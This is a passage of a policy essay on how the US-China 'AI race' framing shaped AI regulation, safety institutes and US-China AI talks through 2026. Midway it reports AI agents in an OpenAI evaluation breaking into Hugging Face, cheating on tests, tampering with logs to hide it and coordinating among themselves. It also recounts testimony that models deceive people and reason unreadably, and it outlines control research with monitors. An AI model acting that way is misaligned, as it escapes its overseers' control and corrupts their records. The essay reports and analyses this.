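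Ideas from AI safety may have helped the companies most here. OpenAI's submission contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with authoritarian Chinese AI, as Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner had both done the previous year. Aschenbrenner had also called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power infrastructure. The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI borrowed from them. But the belief that AGI is near and decisive is more useful to a company seeking public support for expensive data centres than to one that only wants regulators to leave it alone.

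The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its opening line described the US as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up infrastructure construction and buy more AI for the government, especially the armed forces.

Several people responsible for AI policy had close ties to companies that stood to gain. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, the former commissioner who said China was racing towards AGI, has advised Palantir's chief executive. None of them came to government through the AI safety network that supplied people to the Biden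 administration.

Krishnan rejects the first step of the critics' chain, the idea of imminent AGI, which he has called "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Officials who agree with him can still speak of a race in Sacks's sense of a race to spread American technology. The argument against regulation continued after the change of administration, even though important officials had dropped the premise that supposedly produced it.

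### Congress and the super PACs

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill, but the ban didn't become law. Supporters had warned that without it America would lose the AI arms race to China. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

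That August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that it thinks would help China. Meta launched two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support candidates for state office elsewhere.

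Money on this scale changes the incentives of politicians who have no view about AGI. A candidate who supports a state safety law now risks expensive advertisements accusing them of helping China. To work, the accusation only has to be easy to understand, and voters can understand it without following an argument about self-improving machines.

### Trump's postponed order

In May 2026 President Trump gave the race as his reason for postponing a safety measure. The release of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed banks and security officials. The White House drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. In *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Binkley (2026) reported for the Associated Press that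 Trump said America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, according to Semafor. Its unnamed sources say the three succeeded because they could appeal to accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. China was only part of their case. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Sacks raised two objections that did not depend on China: the voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice, and a later president could make it compulsory.

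Sacks also reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A lobbyist who relied on the safety community for cover would hardly use "doomers" as an insult. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the draft, although OpenAI had invoked China throughout its submission the year before. So a company can cite the race with China when asking for favours and still accept some supervision.

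The victory was short-lived, because Trump signed an order on 2 June. The lobbying had delayed it by 12 days and cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) calls the signed order considerably weaker than the draft, while Lennett calls the two versions nearly identical. The shorter review is the best-documented change. The review was voluntary in both versions, and Lennett says both ruled out compulsory licensing.

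The Trump administration presented even a safety review as a way to stay ahead. In the opening of the executive order, which Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reproduces, the administration attributes America's lead partly to the country's refusal to burden companies with regulation. It also promises to strengthen "our global AI dominance".

Trump's voters weren't demanding that he leave the companies alone. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a safety group that Max Tegmark co-founded, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute wants such rules, so its poll calls for some caution. But more than 60 prominent Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter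 asking him to require testing and approval.

### Would fewer rules help America win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether scrapping safety rules would make a country more secure even if the race is real. Most other critics of the race story deny that there is a race, or say that cooperation would be better. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that scrapping the rules would improve security. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions: that a faster country will gain a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the rules.

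Against the first assumption, he reports that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores converge as both countries' models approach the top of a test, even if one country stays just as many months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026, estimates that China's best models match the scores American models achieved six and a half months earlier, so the United States still has a short lead.

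On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law requires and who is liable for harm. He points out that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry and says they helped create Tesla and BYD. Cars are an imperfect comparison, because buyers abroad didn't treat a six-month delay as a defeat.

The review in Trump's order allows a more direct test. Sacks has said that America is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". If the whole delay came out of that lead, a 90-day review would use up a third to a half of it, and a 30-day review a ninth to a sixth. But a developer can keep working on its next model while a release is delayed, so a company whose models all come out three months late still produces as many a year. Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones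 would also have to wait longer for something to copy.

So the national lead would probably shrink by much less than 90 days. A company that took part would still lose up to three months of sales from a better product, and a competitor could skip the review because it was voluntary. Companies therefore have a good commercial reason to oppose a long review, whatever they believe about China.

Abiri tests the third assumption with a timetable taken from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate. In the near term, deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. In the medium term, it helps small groups develop biological weapons. In the long term, competitors may deploy AGI that nobody can control. Rivals can exploit the first two dangers, and the third threatens every country. If each government drops its rules for fear that the others will, they all end up more exposed, hence the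 article's title.

Abiri is more persuasive about disinformation and biological weapons than about a possible AGI. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself soon may think a six-month lead matters more than anything else. Abiri's evidence that leads don't last comes from a period of more gradual progress, so the reply to that person is the argument about control in *The Manhattan Trap*.

He writes that deregulation is popular because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. He does not list safety writers among the causes, and in this part of his argument he cites Amodei only as a source on the dangers.

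### How much of the charge survives?

The record supports a narrower charge than the one critics make. Safety writers helped persuade Biden officials that the first country to build AGI might keep a permanent lead. The same idea has been useful to people asking the government for money, power plants or a crash programme, from Altman in 2017 to the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The critics have a strong argument in these cases, because people asking for that much help need to show that the prize is large enough to justify it.

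In the campaign against regulation, by contrast, companies began using China as an argument before the hawkish turn, often against bills that safety advocates supported, and they rarely had to mention AGI. No official in the cases above gave up safety rules he had favoured because a safety writer had convinced him that AGI would be decisive. The companies would very probably have made the same argument without Bostrom's or Aschenbrenner's writing.

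But safety advocates may have made the argument harder to answer. Sacks's remark that every month counts is an odd claim about a contest to sell chips and software. A lead of a few months may have some commercial value, since early customers can be reluctant to switch, but it could decide the future only if AI were about to improve itself very quickly. Advocates who have spent years warning that this might happen can't easily tell a senator that a few months don't matter.

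Some AI safety advocates say that the US has months to spare. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in AI safety among other fields, argues that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that China keeps up only with American help. If that help stopped, the US would have time to slow down and make its systems safe. The argument is consistent, but anyone who makes it accepts that a slowdown is reasonable only if the US stays ahead. A listener who doubts that the help can be cut off will conclude that the US must not slow down.

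Amodei ran into this problem in September 2026, when he joined other industry leaders in calling for a coordinated slowdown and also asked the government to keep its chip controls. Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he didn't want to give up America's edge over China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the leaders' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

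Trump had already given China as a reason for not slowing down in May, and didn't need Amodei to supply it. But Amodei had spent two years telling Washington how dangerous it would be for China to build powerful AI first, so he was badly placed to object when the president gave that reason again.

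## What did the national-security framing gain in Washington, and what did it cost?

Safety advocates who wanted Washington to act had a practical reason to present AI as a national-security issue. Congress has committees for defence, intelligence and homeland security, with money behind them and staff who plan for disasters that haven't happened yet, but it has none for human extinction. An advocate who told a senator's aide that software might kill everyone risked sounding like a crank, whereas cyberattacks, biological weapons and China were already part of the aide's job. Samm Sacks's "open secret" about attaching the word China to a proposal is the cynical version of this argument about access.

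The risk of sounding strange was real and remains. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies, Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) still attributed claims about imminent rogue-AI attacks largely to "science-fiction anxieties". President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

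Advocates who talked about national security often argued both that AI itself could endanger the country, by helping terrorists or escaping its developers' control, and that China might pull ahead. Most of what they gained in Washington depended on concern about AI itself, and much of the harm came from the fear of China.

### What did advocates gain?

The AI safety field gained people inside the government, including the network that wrote the chip controls and the Horizon fellows in Congress and the federal agencies. An office with no AI expertise has good reason to welcome a specialist with outside backing, and a specialist who works there every day has time to explain an unfamiliar risk. Showing what the fellows changed is much harder than showing where they worked.

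The clearest gain in policy was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they were protecting it from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Loss of control entered federal policy as one of several security threats, because the order's definition of a dangerous model covered the evasion of human control through deception alongside help with weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks.

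This is the best evidence for the access argument, because Biden used a defence law to impose a duty on AI companies, a use Congress had never voted for. But the duty depended on a presidential order, so a later president could end it, and Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The review of new models that Trump introduced in June 2026, also on national-security grounds, was voluntary.

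The third gain was a pair of government institutes for testing AI. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up its own inside the Commerce Department. According to eWeek, the British institute's original goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, so it didn't need a narrow security mission to get started. Security may have mattered more for its survival. By June 2025 new governments in both countries had taken the word "safety" out of the institutes' names, but neither had closed its institute.

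### What happened when "safety" became "security"?

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he linked the name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The release did not mention AI escaping human control.

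Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Critics doubted that only the name had changed. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the defence partnership as a turn towards military and intelligence uses of AI, and warned that the systems' cyber vulnerabilities could themselves threaten national security.

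Ten days later Kyle cautiously raised loss of control again. He wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, citing the International AI Safety Report and saying that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Kyle, 2025). He evidently saw room for this concern alongside that of a democratic lead, because he used the same passage in a statement to Parliament that also asked democracies to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

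The institute's later actions are better evidence than what Kyle said. techUK (2025), the British technology industry's trade association, reported that alignment and control was one of three priorities in the institute's May 2025 research agenda. The institute also advertised jobs on its Control and Alignment teams. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes the teams' purpose as "to counter loss of control".

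Control research assumes that a model may try to defeat its safeguards. One group of researchers uses a stand-in system to play the hostile model, and another tries to catch it with software monitors and human auditors. The institute thinks these methods stop working reliably once models become too capable for the auditors to check, so it also supports alignment research.

In July 2025 the institute started a £15 million fund for this research, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) quotes the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, on systems that might act "beyond our ability to control". The first round grew to more than £27 million for over 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute considered a similar programme in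 2026 unlikely, so this may have been one-off funding. But work on loss of control clearly continued after the renaming, and it seems to have grown for at least a year. Those who lost most were the people who wanted the institute to study bias, which Kyle said other parts of his department would handle.

The American renaming went differently. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Like critics in AI safety, Lutnick objected to the use of national security as a pretext, but he thought its purpose was to regulate companies, not to help them race.

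Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That made loss of control easy to leave out, because the evidence for it in June 2025 came mostly from experiments. He also wanted staff to search adversaries' systems for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior". He didn't ask for similar tests on American models, which could show whether a model was deceiving its developers. The centre's other tasks included assessing the state of international competition and working for "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

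The critics' third charge, that the warning about a rival replaced the warning about control, fits this job description better than it fits anything in the British documents. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, said the new name marked a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". But a job description is weaker evidence than a budget or a list of experiments. The administration also hadn't abandoned the subject entirely, since the White House called for funding similar to Britain's alignment fund a week before Britain launched it.

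Kyle stretched the word "security" to cover a model acting against its developers, while Lutnick used it for threats from people and foreign systems. The word alone settled very little, so advocates who relied on it depended on how the next official would use it.

### Did the framing lower safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a harsher accusation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025). They consider existential risk speculative, and they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using it, together with a supposed arms race with China, to speed AI into military use under weaker standards than other technologies have to meet.

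Their argument depends on how engineers normally use the word "safety". Society first decides, through elected officials and regulators, how much harm it will accept from a technology. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped invent this approach. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr was working during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race doesn't by itself require giving up strict limits.

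Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies borrowed safety terms without the limits attached to them. A "safety case" is traditionally a documented argument that a system meets an existing target, but they say Google DeepMind uses the phrase for a way of setting the target. Other promises, such as that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", come with no probability and no definition of catastrophe. A military buyer who recognises the words may assume that the product meets the military standard.

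They also think that using "safety" for alignment and hypothetical capabilities made the word easier to dismiss. Their example is Vice President JD Vance's remark that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance said it would be won by building, and mentioned reliable power plants, though engineers consider reliability part of safety.

Khlaaf and Myers West show convincingly that the companies' definitions are looser than the engineering ones, but they are less convincing about the cause. AI companies had a commercial motive to avoid strict targets, and no one could set them for a general-purpose model because it has no single use. They would answer that such a model therefore doesn't belong in a weapons system, which is a reasonable conclusion whatever one thinks about China.

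Blaming AI safety as a whole is also odd. Max Tegmark, who fears extinction, asks for the same kind of numerical limit that Starr did. The accusation is fairer when aimed at people who told the Pentagon it must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead. The paper cites a January 2025 article in which Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official, urged Trump to preserve America's advantage in AI. But Amodei's insistence on a lead doesn't show that military testers relaxed a standard because of him.

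### Arguing from a premise you reject

People who want influence often have to reason from what officials already believe. Zvi Mowshowitz did this in the May 2025 post that Richard Ngo criticised. The Trump administration was scrapping Biden's diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers to decide how many American AI chips they could buy, and encouraging large sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. David Sacks defended the change as a way to win the AI race.

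Zvi answered Sacks by assuming, as Sacks did, that the goal was to win the AI race. He argued that America was ahead largely because it had more and better chips, and that chips sold to the Gulf states or Malaysia could end up serving China. He added that Nvidia didn't need those customers, because Western buyers would take every chip it could make. A government that cared only about winning should therefore keep some rule of this kind. In the same post, he disagreed with putting the race ahead of human survival, and said that if anyone built superintelligence before learning how to align it, people would die or lose control of the future.

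Ngo thought it was a bad idea to offer this reasoning, though he didn't claim it was invalid. He wrote that people who think in abstractions often see a slide towards some bad outcome as inevitable, and then feel almost offended when others fail to slide. He called this mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". He admitted to a harmless version himself. When a kind shopkeeper charges less than the market price, part of him wants to explain that the shopkeeper doesn't understand economics.

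Ngo thought the mistake was much more serious in AI safety, and he gave Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as another example. If the government was damaging its own chances in a race that Mowshowitz didn't want, he asked, why advise it to stop? He retold an old joke about an engineer who is about to die on a guillotine that keeps jamming, and who points out the fault.

A commenter called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz by setting out the logic:

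- X: it is good for the US to build superintelligence fast, before China does.
- Y: the US should have rules that make it harder for China to catch up.
- Z: nobody should build superintelligence soon.

On this reading, Mowshowitz supports Y because he believes Z. His readers in government believe X but reject Y. By showing that X is also a reason for Y, he gives them a reason to support Y without first having to persuade them of Z. Lawyers and lobbyists argue this way all the time, and it is not dishonest if the speaker is open about their own view, as Mowshowitz was.

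Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, disputed the link between Z and Y. He argued that anyone who wants superintelligence to come later should welcome American blunders that slow American companies, even if some of the chips go elsewhere, because other countries would use them less well or not use them for AGI at all. He took seriously the counter-argument that the West could more easily enforce a ban on AGI research, or negotiate one with China, if it held most of the chips. But he would still give up that advantage for a few more years before AGI arrived.

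Orthonormal's defence works for the chip rules if keeping chips scarce makes a pause easier, but it doesn't cover the rest of the post. Mowshowitz also recommended faster permits for power plants and more skilled immigration, both of which would help American companies build AI sooner. And he told officials that they were wrong to focus on market share in chips, because the race that mattered was the one to superintelligence. An official who believes that winning means selling more chips is probably less dangerous than one who believes it means building superintelligence first. Someone who accepted Mowshowitz's correction but not his warnings would have moved in the wrong direction by Mowshowitz's own standards.

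He shared some of his readers' beliefs. "I strongly want America to have the lead in frontier highly capable AI," he wrote. He wanted the lead but rejected the haste, a distinction that is hard to get across in an argument about how to win.

Arguing from an official's own premise is safest when the official won't change their mind about it anyway and can use it to justify little beyond what the speaker recommends. The belief that America must win the AI race fails the second condition badly. Officials can use it to justify chip controls, but also fewer safety rules, a crash programme or secrecy.

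### Did the 2026 incidents vindicate the framing?

Defenders of the security framing could always argue that it would prove useful once AI did something alarming, because people who understood the danger would already have the attention of officials who could act. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested that prediction. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, later described the attack to the Senate (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

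OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

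If each of the 10,000 agents counts as one test of OpenAI's containment, the containment failed 7 per cent of the time. That falls in the lowest of the four reliability levels on the engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, which tolerates a failure rate of 1 to 10 per cent. The highest level tolerates no more than one failure in 10,000. The comparison is crude, because the agents influenced one another. But it supports Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that AI companies are far from meeting ordinary safety standards, and it counts against their view that the risk of a model undermining its developers' safety measures is too speculative to plan for.

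Security institutions did take up the subject. The week OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were promoting their AI Kill Switch Act. Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?*, citing Reuters, reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario". On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI".

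The witnesses included people whom a security committee might once have found eccentric, and the committee listened as they described loss of control in the full sense. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests models for deception, said that researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. When a senator asked him how far away AI was from reasoning in a form that people can't read, he replied "Minus 12 months," because researchers had seen it in an OpenAI model the year before. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described companies putting AI in charge of building the AI that builds the next AI.

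Senators also raised China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the US at a disadvantage if China didn't accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. His point was good, but it meant that a hearing about American agents attacking an American company had become partly an argument about China.

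The committee also grouped different dangers together under security. Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity firm Dragos, described a person using AI to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Changing passwords would not help against a model that is deceiving its developers, but it is much easier for a homeland security committee to understand and fund.

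Some of the strongest demands didn't depend on national security. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing as head of a security subcommittee, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked for strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. The day before the hearing, the legal group LASST had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law.

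The Trump administration's response combined concern about the incidents with the old goal of winning. In a voluntary White House accord in September, AI companies promised to work to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways" and to use independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times.

In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders included the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force's stated aim was to keep America in the lead, but that it also had to review how the government learns about breaches and other AI incidents. Clayton saw no conflict between the two. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks,"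 he said, in remarks that Townhall quotes from the Wall Street Journal.

Clayton's position is close to Aschenbrenner's, except that it doesn't include the leader slowing down to work on safety. Still, by 17 October he was discussing mandatory incident reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) connects this with a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI that hacks websites. Mandatory reports would restore a little of what Trump abolished when he revoked Biden's order.

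Defenders of the national-security framing deserve credit for correctly predicting that loss of control would return to Washington's agenda partly as a security issue. But they can't claim that years of access had prepared officials for it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) says that policymakers had often treated such capabilities as a concern for the future. That changed only after a break-in, which any security official can recognize as a crime without having read about alignment. The witnesses from METR and Apollo were useful because they knew how the agents behaved, and their testimony would have been just as useful if nobody in AI safety had ever called for a lead over China.

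The access also has a limit, and more incidents may not remove it. Reporting rules, liability and kill switches are based on the assumption that a company can control its product if it tries hard enough, or that someone can still turn it off. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers have no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning they can't read. An official who accepted that would have to consider not building some systems, and would then have to answer Ernst's question about China. Clayton's task force has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend what the government should do.

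## Did the hawkish turn damage talks with China?

Diplomats could test Senator Ernst's claim that China wouldn't pause by asking what China would accept and what it would want in return. Critics say the hawkish turn spoiled the diplomats' chances of doing so. They argue that Chinese officials won't discuss a shared danger with a country that cuts off their supply of chips and promises to beat them.

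### The first official talks

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to discuss the dangers of AI. Biden had tightened the chip controls a month earlier. Even so, Xi and his foreign minister seemed to believe that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four participants told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments' later statements fit this account. Keaten and Chan reported for the Associated Press, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that the White House had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. Beijing said its envoys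 had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure".

Geneva is the critics' best example, but chips weren't the only problem there. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the dialogue like past climate talks, as one part of a wider effort to steady relations, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A diplomat sent to improve relations in general will naturally raise the biggest grievance, which for China was chips.

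The American choice of envoy can't have helped. Tarun Chhabra, who led the delegation with Seth Center of the State Department, was also a key architect of the chip controls, so Chinese officials heard about the dangers of AI from a man who had worked to keep advanced AI chips out of China. A government that wanted to keep safety separate from containment would have sent someone else, though no participant has blamed the choice for the talks' failure in published remarks.

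Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two other explanations. He thought Chinese officials found loss of control abstract, because China was mainly spreading AI through its existing industries. He also said they "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The first explanation could hold even if the US had never restricted chips. The second is hard to separate from Sullivan's own policy. He had said in a 2022 speech that the US must keep as large a lead as possible, which gave Chinese officials who remembered it good reason to be suspicious of such proposals.

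Six months after Geneva, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The chip controls were still in force, and Biden's party had just lost the presidency. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". The promise was narrow, and it was easy to make because neither government wanted to let a machine launch its missiles, but China had still accepted a limit on AI despite its anger about chips.

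Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a much more laissez-faire view and didn't seem interested. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026, for Reuters) reported that the talks planned for September 2026 would be the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Sullivan has an obvious interest in blaming his successors, but the new administration had also revoked Biden's AI order on its first day, which suggests it was less worried about AI than Biden's had been.

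### How Mythos revived the talks

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both Washington and Beijing. People in industry and government thought it could break into government databases, banks and health services. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, this shared alarm had led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Sullivan said the administration's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks."

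The presidents signed nothing on AI in Beijing, as Stan noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), but they agreed to start a dialogue. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes both countries as worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. Misuse was easier to agree on than loss of control had been in Geneva, because a government can worry about criminals using Mythos without believing that superintelligence is possible.

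Both sides remained suspicious. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He said China was behind because it lacked computing power, and that some Chinese technologists had been impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". American officials also remembered China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Obama. Many in Washington now believe the resulting agreements put American companies at a disadvantage.

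According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Trump wanted to talk because he feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further, but neither suspicion stopped the talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in September, so the teams discussed AI alongside tariffs and farm exports. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) said they had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's public rejection of AI guardrails at the same time.

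Xi then spent three days in Washington. On 26 September the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. The White House called the wider talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would resume by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

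An incident channel needs more than a telephone. Paul Triolo, the analyst who traced the origins of the chip controls, explained the steps to the American broadcaster VOA:

1. Each government requires its own major AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. Each side assigns technical staff to run the channel, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution.

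He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

Washington would struggle with the first step because it can't reliably warn Beijing about incidents that companies may not disclose. In October Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force, was still only discussing mandatory reporting, and much of the industry had spent years telling politicians that regulation helps China. Race rhetoric can therefore hinder cooperation even if it offends no Chinese official.

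Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences and would keep competing for supremacy in AI.

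### What did Shenzhen produce?

Six days after Bessent's speech, the US restricted China's remote use of American chips. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November and greeted each other warmly. The new chip rule took effect that day, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The presidents met for an hour and left almost everything about AI to be worked out later. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Chinese officials in Geneva had treated American concerns about control as academic, but now Xi was raising the subject himself. The Chinese account didn't mention chips.

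The next day Bessent gave CNBC more specifics. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That would extend the promise made in Peru well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments haven't explained how anyone would check compliance. They must also still decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do, including whether it's enough for an officer to approve a machine's target list in two seconds.

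Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the governments had agreed only in principle to explore an incident channel, and that its scope remained unclear. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

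So a new chip restriction didn't wreck a summit three days later, but Trump seems to have thought a harsher one might have. American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

### Talks among scientists

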